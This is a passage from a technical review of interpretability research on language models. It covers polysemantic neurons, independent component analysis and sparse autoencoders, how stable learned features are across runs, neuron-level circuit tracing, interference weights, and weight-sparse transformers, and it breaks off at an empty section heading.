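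Removing one of these directions from a neuron's input weights reduced the neuron's activation to nearly zero on texts that matched that direction and hardly changed it on the others. This result partly follows from the design, because each text was assigned to the direction it matched best. A separate check used texts generated from the written description of each direction. Between 46% and 71% of the descriptions, depending on the layer, produced texts that activated the neuron significantly more than neutral texts did, compared with 17% to 25% for random directions.

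### Which neurons researchers see

Most of the clear examples come from searches that favour them. Probing is used to find the neuron that best matches a concept chosen in advance. If each of 100 concepts had a dedicated neuron in Pythia 6.9B, those neurons would make up only 0.02% of the model's total. Searches for recurring neurons also select a minority that is likely to be unusually easy to interpret. PRISM and ROTATE used random samples, which better represent the typical neuron, and in Llama the typical PRISM description was nearly useless.

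The strongest activations make neurons look more selective than they are. Gurnee and colleagues examined a neuron in an early layer that responds to many unrelated phrases. Over 10 billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest activations were on German words beginning with "Schönhe", so a researcher who read only those 20 would have concluded that the neuron detects German vocabulary. Avrahamy and colleagues measured a related effect by having a language model judge their neuron descriptions against ones written from the most activating texts. Their descriptions won 63% to 69% of the comparisons on texts ranked 100th to 500th by activation. Against another method based on top texts, their descriptions also won on these moderate activations but nearly tied on the strongest.

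The low counts from NeuronScope have the same weakness, because they cover only texts that activate a neuron strongly. A neuron might respond strongly to two concepts and weakly to twenty more. Only the strong responses count towards $k$ as defined here, but the weaker ones still affect what the neuron writes to the residual stream.

Other errors make neurons look more polysemantic than they are. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that responds to passive verbs, to prepositions next to them and to past participles that modify nouns. These would get three labels, but all of them occur in phrases such as "the letter written by her", and the network may treat them as one concept. The quantities and indefinite articles in PRISM's example may also be related, since both occur in "a dozen" and "a week". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that a model may have coherent concepts with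 no natural human description, and that researchers have explored these much less than familiar ones. A neuron that responds to such a concept would fail every test based on labels or written descriptions.

Proving that a neuron has only one meaning is harder still. The French neuron also fires on French names in English text, which might be an exception or part of the concept it detects. To rule out a second, very rare feature, researchers would have to search billions of tokens without knowing what they were looking for.

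### What the neurons imply for the worry

Mixing does not always prevent researchers from identifying single-concept neurons. The French and JavaScript neurons are very close to single-concept units, though nobody can prove that they are perfectly pure. It is fair to say that mixing does prevent this for the typical neuron, which has a near-Gaussian input and no close counterpart in another copy of the model. We don't yet know whether such neurons are at least low-degree. The counts of two to five concepts suggest that many are, while the compound-word neurons and Jermyn and colleagues' toy networks suggest that others respond to far too many features to list.

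A neuron that combines many features has a bell-shaped input and is hard to label. Both follow from the weights it has learned, so the Gaussian shape seems to be more a symptom than the cause of the difficulty. Avrahamy and colleagues studied random neurons in Llama and Gemma, most of which probably have near-Gaussian inputs if those models resemble GPT-2. They still found directions within the neurons' weights that controlled different responses. These neurons may be hard to label because a whole neuron is too coarse a unit.

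## Finding interpretable directions by their departure from Gaussian

If whole neurons are too coarse a unit, researchers need another way to choose directions. Mixing features makes values more Gaussian, so researchers can look for the directions along which values are least Gaussian, as independent component analysis does explicitly. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs), the more common tool, are instead trained to find directions that can describe each activation with only a few nonzero strengths. The two aims overlap because a value that is zero on most tokens is far from Gaussian.

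### Independent component analysis

ICA starts from a table of activations with one row per token. It centres the data by subtracting the mean of each coordinate, then whitens it by applying a linear map that removes all correlations and gives every direction a variance of 1. If two sparse features have directions 53 degrees apart, for example, their scatter plot is a slanted cross, and whitening makes its arms perpendicular. After whitening, ICA only has to find a rotation.

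FastICA searches for this rotation. Liu and Han describe it as choosing perpendicular directions $\mathbf{w}_1, \mathbf{w}_2, \dots$ of length 1 that maximise

$$\sum_j \mathbb{E}\big[G(\mathbf{w}_j\cdot\mathbf{z})\big], \qquad G(u)=\log\cosh u$$

where $\mathbf{z}$ is a whitened activation and the average is over all tokens. For Gaussian values with variance 1, the average of $G$ is 0.375. For a value that is $\pm 10$ on 1% of tokens and 0 on the rest, which also has variance 1, it is 0.093. Sparse features therefore lower the average, so "maximise" is a loose description. In practice, FastICA looks for directions where the average is an extreme of either kind. It could use the fourth power instead of $G$, but outliers would then dominate. A value ten standard deviations from the mean adds 10,000 to a sum of fourth powers and only 9.3 to a sum of $G$.

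The algorithm begins with random directions and repeatedly replaces each one with

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{z}\tanh(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{z})] - \mathbb{E}[1-\tanh^2(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{z})]\,\mathbf{w}$$

before making them all perpendicular and of length 1 again. If the data were jointly Gaussian, the two terms would cancel for every $\mathbf{w}$, and the algorithm would have no reason to prefer any direction.

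### Sparse autoencoders

An SAE is a small network that researchers train on another model's activations. In the standard form that Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) give in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, it computes

$$\mathbf{h} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{b}_E), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_D\mathbf{h}+\mathbf{b}_D$$

and training minimises

$$\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda\sum_j |h_j|$$

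The first equation encodes the activation $\mathbf{x}$ as a long list of strengths, most of them zero. Each entry is called a latent and has a direction, which is a column of $W_D$. The second equation rebuilds the activation by adding up the directions of the active latents, each multiplied by its strength. For a word in a French contract, the result might be 3 times a "French" direction plus 2 times a "legal" direction. The first term of the loss penalises errors in the rebuilt activation, and the second penalises using many latents or large strengths.

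The penalty also makes the strengths too small. If one feature is present at strength $s$ and its latent has exactly the right direction, the loss is $(s-h)^2+\lambda h$, which is smallest at $h = s-\lambda/2$. TopK SAEs avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the $k$ largest strengths for each activation.

The main limit of ICA is that it returns at most as many directions as the activations have dimensions. For Gemma 2 2B that is 2,304, whereas an SAE for the same model can have 73,728 latents. If a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, ICA has to leave some out, even though the data may determine all their directions. But ICA needs much less training data. Liu and Han fitted it to one million activations per layer. They note that each SAE in Gemma Scope, a public collection for the Gemma 2 models, took 4 to 16 billion training tokens.

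### What ICA finds in three language models

Liu and Han applied FastICA to GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base, at every layer of the residual stream and on the token embeddings. They compared the excess kurtosis of activations along random directions, the directions of public SAEs and the ICA components. In all three models, random directions were close to Gaussian, SAE directions were less so, and ICA components were the least Gaussian.

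ICA's lead is unsurprising, since it selects directions for being non-Gaussian. The SAE result is more informative, because an SAE's training loss does not include kurtosis. The departures are also large, with a median excess kurtosis of about 24 among 50 components that Liu and Han sampled from GPT-2 Small. In the hypothetical model with 768 dimensions, the direction of a single ordinary feature had only 1.3, though a feature three times as strong as the rest had 53. ICA may favour such strong features.

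To test whether the components are interpretable, Liu and Han had annotators label a sample of 50 from each model. For each component, an annotator read the highest-scoring texts, proposed a label, and then wrote sentences that should activate the component and similar sentences that should not. One component in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small, labelled "gaming language", scored 21.5 on advice about when to fight a dragon and 0.2 on a sentence with the same structure about when to leave before dinner.

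| Model | High confidence | Medium | Low | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 44 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 43 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B Base | 40 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 127 | 8 | 7 | 8 |

This success rate is far higher than that of the searches through randomly chosen neurons. Liu and Han describe the annotators as experts but do not name them or say how many there were. A second expert tested the 127 high-confidence labels with new sentences and judged 121 supported and six partly supported. However, this expert knew the original labels. The sample was also limited to components on which FastICA had converged, and nobody labelled random directions for comparison.

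The published list of components allows a more direct test of the link between kurtosis and meaning. Ten of the 150 components have an excess kurtosis of 1.2 or less. The annotators labelled only one of these with high confidence, and six were unclear. They labelled 126 of the other 140 with high confidence. The annotators could see each component's kurtosis as they worked, which may have influenced them, but the difference is large.

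The near-Gaussian part of the activations may still contain features. ICA cannot separate Gaussian features from one another, so any near-Gaussian directions left at the end may be arbitrary mixtures of features. We expect people to fail to label such mixtures even if the underlying features are meaningful.

### Kurtosis and context

To investigate why less Gaussian directions are easier to label, Liu and Han measured how much text it takes to recover each component. They kept only the last token of a passage, then the last two, and so on, until the component was again among the 15 strongest and had its original sign. They stopped at 11 tokens and averaged the results over about 20 passages per component.

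Components with higher excess kurtosis needed less context, with a Spearman rank correlation between $-0.41$ and $-0.50$ in the three models. At one extreme, a component for the word "after" needs only that word and has an excess kurtosis of 298. A Gemma component for references back to one of two recently mentioned alternatives needs 8.6 tokens on average and has an excess kurtosis of 9.8. A repeated word is easier to notice in a list of top examples than a relation that spans a sentence. This could partly explain why earlier research found that SAE latents with higher kurtosis got better scores for automatic descriptions.

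A search for extreme kurtosis may therefore miss features that depend on broad context. Such features can also be present on many tokens, which lowers their kurtosis. Suppose a topic is present on 21% of tokens, always at the same strength. Its values form two separate spikes, but its excess kurtosis is about 0, the same as a Gaussian's. FastICA's $G$ would average 0.367, just below the Gaussian value of 0.375. The third moment would easily distinguish the feature from a Gaussian, so a different objective could find features like this. Liu and Han did find components for broad contexts, including UK civic information and immigration policy, but they can't say how many they missed.

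### Usefulness and convergence

Liu and Han also tested the components on SAEBench, a standard set of tests for SAEs. One test trains a classifier to recognise a concept, such as world news, from a small number of components or latents. ICA was competitive with the public SAEs and consistently better than principal component analysis (PCA). Since ICA and PCA both return at most one direction per dimension, ICA's advantage suggests that non-Gaussianity is a better guide to useful directions than variance.

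Another test removes the components most associated with one class of news and checks whether a classifier for that class gets worse by more than the classifiers for other classes. ICA did better than the SAEs when the test removed few components, but the SAEs matched or outperformed it when the test removed many. Liu and Han caution that this score is sensitive to the benchmark's settings.

FastICA normally converges only when every direction has stopped changing. On a million raw activations from GPT-2 Small, this happened in only 2 of 12 layers. Rescaling every activation vector to length 1 raised the number to 8, and also removed any heavy tails that came only from differences in length. Accepting a layer when 95% of its directions had stopped changing raised the number to 10. For layers that still failed, Liu and Han halved the number of components until the fit succeeded.

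Convergence alone is weak evidence that a component is real, though. With the same rescaling, FastICA converged on 9 layers when it had only 1,000 activations. In 768 dimensions, a direction that points at any one of 1,000 whitened activations has a kurtosis of about 590, even if the data are pure noise, because that one token supplies most of the variance. With a million activations, the same effect adds only about 0.6 in 768 dimensions, but about 5 in all 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, so components there with low kurtosis could be accidents of the sample. The tests on newly written sentences are better evidence.

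### Better separation of concepts

SAE latents separate concepts better than the original coordinates. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, compared the two on labelled texts. They scored each unit by how much its activations differ between concepts, with 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. On four classes of news, the coordinates of Gemma 2 2B averaged 0.37, compared with 0.65 for an SAE with about 16,000 latents and 0.71 for one with about 65,000.

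The scoring rule probably exaggerates the gain, because any unit active for only one concept gets a 1, even a rare latent that happens to fire a few times, always on sports news. Many latents also remained shared between concepts. Fereidouni and colleagues found that, of the 80 most active units for each of four parts of speech, about 18% were common to all four in the smaller SAE, compared with 38% for the coordinates.

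They also plotted activations separately for each concept, and the distributions were approximately Gaussian for both latents and coordinates. The curves for different concepts overlapped in some units and were clearly separated in others. Units with well-separated curves can distinguish concepts, as in the earlier example of French and English tokens.

### Random networks and random dictionaries

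A direction can be non-Gaussian and easy to label without reflecting anything the model learned. In the earlier example of 1,024 words with perpendicular vectors, the direction for a single word had an excess kurtosis of about 1,019, which would be the same if the vectors were random. Any network that gives each word a consistent vector has such directions.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with random weights. A language model then described a sample of latents from each SAE and used the descriptions to predict where the latents were active. In many settings, particularly with the larger models, the prediction scores for the trained and random networks were similar. As a control,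 Heap and colleagues gave each occurrence of a token a new random vector, and the scores fell to about chance.

A random network can preserve sparse structure in its input. If the input is $\mathbf{x}=D\mathbf{s}$, where the columns of $D$ are directions and $\mathbf{s}$ holds their sparse strengths, multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives $(WD)\mathbf{s}$, which has new directions with the same strengths. In toy experiments, random networks with a nonlinearity even seemed to make their inputs sparser.

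The kind of latent did differ. In trained networks, latents in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, whereas in random networks they tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every depth. Heap and colleagues do not conclude that SAEs find nothing beyond what is in a random network, and they cite two earlier results that suggest otherwise. Description scores distinguished trained from random single-layer transformers, and SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones.

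The same doubt applies to ICA. Of the 150 components that Liu and Han sampled, 54 mainly respond to particular words and 11 to spelling or other surface forms. Many of these might also exist in an untrained network, but Liu and Han did not test one. An untrained network is less likely to have components for gaming language or for a reference to one of two alternatives.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised the dictionary instead of the language model. They trained ordinary SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and compared them with three restricted versions. One fixed the latents' directions at random values, and another fixed the encoder, which determines when each latent is active. The third let each direction move but kept its cosine with its random starting direction at 0.8 or above.

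The third version nearly matched full training, scoring 0.88 against 0.90 for automatic descriptions and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of editing facts. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that good scores on the usual tests do not show that an SAE has found meaningful features.

However, a cosine of 0.8 leaves plenty of room for learning. A direction can have that cosine with its starting point and still have a cosine of 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to the starting point, whereas two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of only 0.02. The stricter versions did worse on some tests. In one comparison, full training captured 85% of the activation variance, while fixed directions captured 58% and a fixed encoder 60%. Fixed directions also scored only 0.57 to 0.62 for editing facts. They did as well as full training (0.70) when a classifier had to recognise a concept from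 one latent, but with tens of thousands of latents to choose from, one of them will often match a concept by chance.

Ease of description is also a poor guide to a latent's effect on the model. Wang and colleagues trained 90 SAEs on three language models and measured how well adding a latent's direction to a model's activations steered the model's output. SAEs with better descriptions tended to steer better, but the correlation was weak (Kendall's rank correlation of about 0.30). If we ignore ties, the SAE with better descriptions steered better in about 65% of pairs. The correlation disappeared when Wang and colleagues selected the latents that changed the model's predictions most.

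### Dictionaries that change between runs

If SAEs recovered a model's true features, training one again should give the same latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. For SAEs with about 131,000 latents, trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the latents were shared between runs. TopK SAEs depended more on the starting weights than SAEs with the penalty on strengths did.

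Changing the size of the dictionary also changes its contents. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, inserted latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Some could replace similar latents, but others added information that the smaller SAE had missed. They then trained another SAE on the larger one's directions and found that these directions often broke down into combinations of latents from a smaller SAE. A larger dictionary might have one latent for French legal text where a smaller one uses "French" and "legal" together. The number of features in a neuron, and therefore its degree $k$, depends on which dictionary we use to count them.

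The instability may be less serious than these results suggest. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 latents each on layer 7 of GPT-2. They counted a latent as reappearing if another run had a direction within about 45 degrees of it. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but most latents reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none.

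The unstable latents mattered much less to the model's predictions. Removing them did little damage, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many of them as of the stable ones to compensate for their lower activity. Their descriptions also mentioned fragments of words more often. "Substring" appeared in 38.9% of descriptions of unstable latents and 11.3% of descriptions of stable ones. New SAEs built from the most stable latents of many runs reconstructed the activations about as well as ordinary SAEs.

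The individual directions of unstable latents change from run to run, but together they span a similar subspace each time, so they are not just noise. This resembles the round cloud of two Gaussian features, where the data determine the plane but not the axes within it. In synthetic data whose true features occupied only a few dimensions, Gerasimov and colleagues likewise found that SAEs recovered the subspace but not the features. In GPT-2, the unstable latents span an effective 59% to 65% of the available dimensions, so knowing their subspace narrows the search only a little.

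### When recovery is guaranteed

In principle, reliable training doesn't require a different kind of data. In an artificial test, Korznikov and colleagues placed 3,200 sparse features in random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When all the features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. A BatchTopK SAE recovered only 3, even though it captured about two thirds of the variance. The data evidently contained enough information to find the features, so the difference came from the training method.

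With a more realistic mixture of common and rare features, TopK recovered 43% of the features and the three other types recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common ones. TopK did well here but was unstable on Llama, so results on artificial data may not reliably predict which method works best on a language model.

Chen and colleagues prove that their training method recovers every feature when the data are the sparse, non-negative sums described earlier. There can be more features than dimensions, but the number of features may grow only as a fixed power of the number of dimensions. The features must also be identifiable from the data in a sense that the paper defines. The proof relies on an SAE with many latents, so that some start in favourable directions.

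The method adjusts each latent's constant, $b$, during training so that the latent is active on a chosen fraction of the data. The right constant is easy to estimate because the weighted sum going into a latent is approximately Gaussian. For example, a latent needs a threshold about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean to be active on 1% of tokens. As with the neuron in the earlier example, the tokens that pass the threshold are much more likely than others to contain the feature that the latent partly matches. Updates based on those tokens then turn the latent further towards that feature.

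To apply the method to a real model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, Chen and colleagues divided the latents into groups with different target frequencies, since some features are much rarer than others. This version reconstructed activations about as well as the best existing methods with the same number of active latents, and its latents were more consistent between runs than those of TopK SAEs.

Language models probably break some of the conditions. A feature for a common topic may not be sparse, and the circular features that Engels and colleagues found have no single direction to recover. We also have no list of a language model's true features to check the result against. Consistency between runs is encouraging, but a training method could produce the same error every time.

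## Whether circuits can still be traced

Even a perfect dictionary of features would not explain how a model computes anything. Suppose a model scores "are" 10 points higher than "is" after "The parents", and 10,000 neurons each contribute 0.001 points to that difference. Each neuron could have a clear meaning, but any 100 of them would account for only 1% of the difference. Conversely, in GPT-2's greater-than circuit, ten neurons together partly reproduce a comparison that none of them computes individually. Whether a small circuit exists depends on how concentrated the contributions are, which histograms and labels of single units can't show.

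### Ablation and attribution

Researchers test a proposed circuit by disabling the rest of the model. In mean ablation, they first record each unit's average activation over a set of texts. They then run the model on a prompt while holding every unit outside the circuit at its average. If the circuit is sufficient, the output should hardly change.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, use two standard scores for such tests. Let $m$ be the quantity to explain, such as the model's score for "are" minus its score for "is", averaged over many prompts. Then

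$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m(\bar C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}$$

where $M$ is the whole model, $C$ the model with only the circuit active, $\bar C$ the model with only the circuit ablated, and $\varnothing$ the model with every unit ablated. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0. For example, suppose the whole model prefers "are" by 5 and the fully ablated model by 1. If the circuit alone gives 4.6 and the model without it gives 1.4, faithfulness is 0.9 and completeness is 0.1.

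If the units' effects add up, faithfulness and completeness always sum to 1, as they do here, so completeness adds no information. It becomes useful when one unit can substitute for another. If either of two neurons is enough to produce "are", a circuit with just one of them has a perfect faithfulness of 1, but its completeness is also 1 because the other neuron still produces "are" when the circuit is removed. Even when both scores are perfect, neurons outside the circuit may be active, since their effects could cancel one another.

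Ablation can test a circuit but is a slow way to find one, because a model has hundreds of thousands of neurons and each needs its own run. Attribution estimates all the neurons' effects at once. Researchers run the model on two prompts, such as "The parents" and "The parent", and record how much each neuron's activation changes. They then multiply that change by the gradient, which is how fast $m$ changes when the activation changes slightly. If a neuron's activation is 2 for "parents" and 0.5 for "parent", and the gradient is 0.3, its attribution is $1.5 \times 0.3 = 0.45$. The neurons with the largest attributions form the circuit.

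A gradient describes only the effect of tiny changes, so this estimate can be far off if the model's response is nonlinear. Integrated gradients, the usual remedy, averages the gradient at several points between the two activations. Arora and colleagues used ten points, but the result can still be noisy in deep models.

RelP gave better results and needs only one gradient calculation. It treats the nonlinear parts of the model as linear near the current input. For instance, it holds the attention weights and the normalisation scale at their current values. It also halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two quantities, as Llama's neurons do. Without this rule, a product of 3 and 2 would give each factor an attribution of 6, for a total of 12 instead of 6. RelP uses these simplifications only to choose the neurons, and the ablation tests run on the original model.

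### Circuits made of neurons

Arora and colleagues looked for circuits in Llama 3.1 8B that make a verb agree with its subject. Their prompts follow four templates, some of which include a distracting noun, as in "The secretaries near the cars". For each template, they used 300 pairs of prompts to choose the circuit and 40 other pairs to test it.

They compared circuits made of neurons, coordinates of the MLP's output, and SAE latents. Earlier circuit studies had usually treated the output coordinates as the "neurons" when comparing them with SAE latents, but each coordinate is a weighted sum of all the neurons in a layer. With integrated gradients, circuits of actual neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of output coordinates, though still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE latents. Switching to RelP closed that gap. About 200 neurons then gave nearly perfect faithfulness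 and completeness, and around 100 were enough to control the verb.

Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 neurons, and the method counts each one separately at every token, so 200 of them is far less than 0.1% of the total. In two Gemma 2 models, circuits built from neurons were also much smaller than those built from MLP outputs. The MLP's output coordinates are in the same space as the coordinates in Conjecture's histograms, so some of the earlier pessimism about neurons came from testing the wrong units.

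The distribution of attributions also helps explain the difference. Neuron attributions had a wider spread and more outliers than those of output coordinates, so a few large ones could account for most of the effect. An MLP output mixes the neurons' contributions before the researcher can rank them.

Neurons in a sparse circuit can still be polysemantic, because they only need to be unambiguous on the circuit's task. In the circuit for sentences like the one about secretaries, one neuron is strongly negative on plural subjects in English and positive, less cleanly, on forms of "to be able to" in Spanish and Portuguese. Another is positive on "it" and negative on various Russian nouns and pronouns. The test sentences are all in English, so the foreign-language meanings never come up and the first neuron works as a plural detector.

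The connections are also much less sparse than the neurons. Arora and colleagues ranked the connections between the 1,000 neurons with the highest attributions, and needed about 100,000 of them, or roughly 100 per neuron, to exceed 80% faithfulness. This is the problem illustrated by the earlier example of many small contributions. A person could read through the list of neurons but not the full set of connections, and Arora and colleagues say that even a reasonably comprehensive list of neurons is too long to interpret easily.

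### The route from Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues asked the chat version of the same model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Answering takes two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues had earlier used a trained dictionary of features to trace these steps in a different model.

The researchers used attribution to select 257 neurons, each responsible for at least 0.5% of the combined score of the model's five most likely next tokens. They picked 23 of these with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The same groups had appeared in the earlier study.

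Arora and colleagues tested what each group does by multiplying the activations of all its neurons by a number between $-4$ and 4. This changed the model's top answer for every group except "state", and the changes fitted the labels. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, for example, the model still named a state capital, but not Austin. In most of a set of 50 such questions, rescaling a single "say a capital" neuron could also change the top answer from the capital to the state. They kept that neuron's activation between zero and twice its normal value, so this result is less likely than the group results to come from pushing the model into an unnatural internal state.

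The steering is good evidence that the model works out the state as an intermediate step, but weaker evidence that the whole circuit is readable, because the researchers chose 23 neurons for their clear descriptions and left out the other 234. Even among the chosen neurons, one of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and a "say Austin" neuron responds to words ending in "un".

### Neurons that read an average

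Some computations depend on many small contributions but can still be easy to follow. In *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, Gibson (2025) studied six attention heads (components that each determine which tokens to read) in the first layer of GPT-2 Small. These heads spread their attention over hundreds of earlier tokens, and that attention depends only weakly on what the tokens are.

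A head's attention to token $i$ is approximately

$$\frac{p_i\,c_i}{\sum_j p_j\,c_j}$$

where $p_i$ depends on the token's position, $c_i$ depends on which token it is, and the $p_i$ add up to 1. The denominator makes this difficult to analyse, because changing one token changes the attention to all the others. But it is an average over many tokens, so it hardly varies. If a head weights 500 positions equally and $c$ varies by 50% from token to token, the denominator varies by only about 2%, assuming that the tokens are independent.

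Gibson therefore measured the denominators on one "calibration text" and treated them as constants. The heads' combined effect on a neuron is then a sum in which each word adds a fixed amount, multiplied by a factor for its position. The fixed amounts come from the model's weights, so a researcher can list the words that most raise or lower a neuron's input without running the model on a large collection of text.

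One neuron's list has "UK", "colour" and "whilst" at the top and "program", "mom" and "color" at the bottom. The neuron distinguishes Commonwealth from American English, and Gibson found it even though it had not activated on the calibration text. The method selected at least 100 neurons, and most of their lists suggested a recognisable property of the surrounding text, such as astronomy, religion or computer code.

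On 1,000 other texts, the approximate and true contributions of the six heads had a median correlation of 0.95. The approximation was worse for texts with an unusual proportion of common words such as "the". For example, it consistently underestimated the response of a religion neuron to the Bible. Gibson tested only cases where the current word is "the", and the derivation relies on first-layer inputs combining words and positions in a simple way.

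Summing helps here because the heads' output is meant to be an average. One occurrence of "colour" is weak evidence of a text's dialect, but hundreds of words together are strong evidence, and the accidental effects of individual words mostly cancel. This cancellation produces bell curves and also makes the denominators predictable. Mixing hinders analysis when a researcher has to separate the terms of a sum, which isn't necessary when the sum itself is the meaningful quantity.

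### Connections that come from interference

Circuits traced from attributions describe what a model does on particular prompts. A more ambitious goal is to read a circuit directly from the weights, so that it holds for every input, but this faces a problem that better features cannot solve.

Suppose an earlier layer writes feature $i$ along direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ and a later layer reads feature $j$ along direction $\mathbf{r}_j$. The virtual weight connecting them is $\mathbf{r}_j\cdot\mathbf{d}_i$. In superposition, few of these products can be exactly zero. With 16,384 features in each layer, there are 268 million virtual weights. If the directions are random in 768 dimensions, chance alone would make about 8,000 of these weights larger than 0.15 in magnitude, and a meaningful connection of that size would be hard to distinguish from them.

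Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call these accidental connections interference weights. They trained a small network to pass 100 features through 20 dimensions, then trained it again from a different random start. The real connections were clearly positive both times, but the interference weights in one network were unrelated to those in the other.

In that network, real connections were mostly larger than accidental ones. But when Olah and colleagues gave a network a more complicated function to compute, the two kinds overlapped in size, so discarding small weights no longer separated them. A more principled test is to remove a weight and see whether the model's predictions get worse, but testing every pair of features this way would take far too much computation in a large model. Olah and colleagues present the note as preliminary and ask readers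 to have low confidence in it, but they suggest that interference weights may be the main obstacle to interpreting a whole model. They also say avoiding these weights was a major reason for tracing circuits one prompt at a time. On a single prompt, a connection matters only if its source feature is active and its target affects the output, which rules out most accidental connections.

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Anthropic researchers then looked for interference weights in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters, which they had trained on real text. They replaced its MLP with a transcoder, which resembles an SAE but learns to predict an MLP's output from its input. They wrote out all the virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and predictions, about 331 million in total.

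The model correctly completes "ACETYLCHOLIN" with "E". But the largest direct connection from the last token, "IN", is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. This connection can only make predictions worse, but training does not remove it because other parts of the model reliably outweigh it.

The researchers measured each weight's effectiveness, meaning how much it changes the model's output probabilities on real text. The weights from "IN" to possible next tokens were approximately normally distributed, but their effectiveness was roughly lognormal and varied by ten orders of magnitude. The median weight was about 10,000 times less effective than the most effective one. This closely parallels the puzzle about activations, because a histogram of the weights shows a bell curve with nothing standing out, even though a few weights affect the output far more than the rest.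 Ranked by effectiveness, "E" was second among the continuations of "IN", behind "T", and "utions" had dropped far down the list.

Selecting weights by effectiveness did not remove every harmful connection. In a feature that responds to the ends of French and other European words, the effective weights were still a mix of helpful and harmful ones. Overall, though, the most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful.

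Most of the virtual weights were also unnecessary. Removing the least effective 70% raised the model's loss by only 0.01 nats (the unit of the usual training loss), and removing 85% raised it by 0.1. But the 30% left after the first cut is still about 99 million of the original 331 million virtual weights, which is 34 times the number of parameters in the original model. Interference weights therefore explain much of the clutter, but removing them did not leave a readable diagram. The researchers suspect that better features would help.

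### Training with fewer connections

If mixing makes circuits hard to read, training a model to mix less should make them easier to read. In November 2025, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained small transformers on Python code, and after every training step they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They began with a normal dense model and gradually reduced the number of nonzero weights over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

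Making the weights sparse reduces the number of terms in each sum. If a neuron has 2,048 independent, equally weighted inputs, its weighted sum has 1/2,048 of their excess kurtosis, compared with a quarter if it has four. A sparse model's residual stream also can't be rotated freely, because rotating a sparse weight matrix generally makes it dense, so the coordinates become privileged. As expected, the kurtosis of the final residual stream rose as Gao and colleagues made the weights sparser.

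To measure the effect on circuits, they wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they trained a set of on/off switches, one for every neuron, attention channel and point where a layer reads or writes a coordinate. Training rewarded accuracy on the task and switching off as many units as possible. They held each switched-off unit at its average value over the whole training distribution.

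Circuits in a sparse model had about one sixteenth as many connections as equally accurate circuits in a dense model with the same overall loss. Removing a circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact badly damaged performance on its task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

The circuit for closing strings has 12 units and 9 connections. In the first layer, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, while another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Later, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where that signal determines which closing mark the model predicts. A person can check every step, which nobody could do with 100,000 connections.

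The comparison of sparse and dense models comes closest to testing the 2023 concern. Reducing the mixing made activations less Gaussian and circuits easier to trace. But sparse weights change both the distribution of activations and the model's connections, so the comparison doesn't show that the Gaussian shape itself made circuits hard to trace. Gao and colleagues also kept only about a quarter of the activations at each unit location, which helped produce smaller circuits.

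Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, partly because modern chips are designed for dense matrices. At a fixed model size, more sparsity gave smaller circuits but worse predictions. Adding parameters while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed gave smaller circuits and better predictions, but the researchers had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. In the more complex tasks, some concepts were still spread over several units that also had other functions.

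In an early attempt to apply the method to ordinary models, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with linear maps, or "bridges", between its activations and those of a dense model. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and used the bridges to apply the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A second experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

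A circuit's measured size also depends on the search method. The trained switches produced far smaller circuits than choosing units by attribution, just as RelP had produced smaller circuits than integrated gradients. The measured size is therefore only an upper limit on the number of parts a model needs.

### Circuits found on narrow prompts

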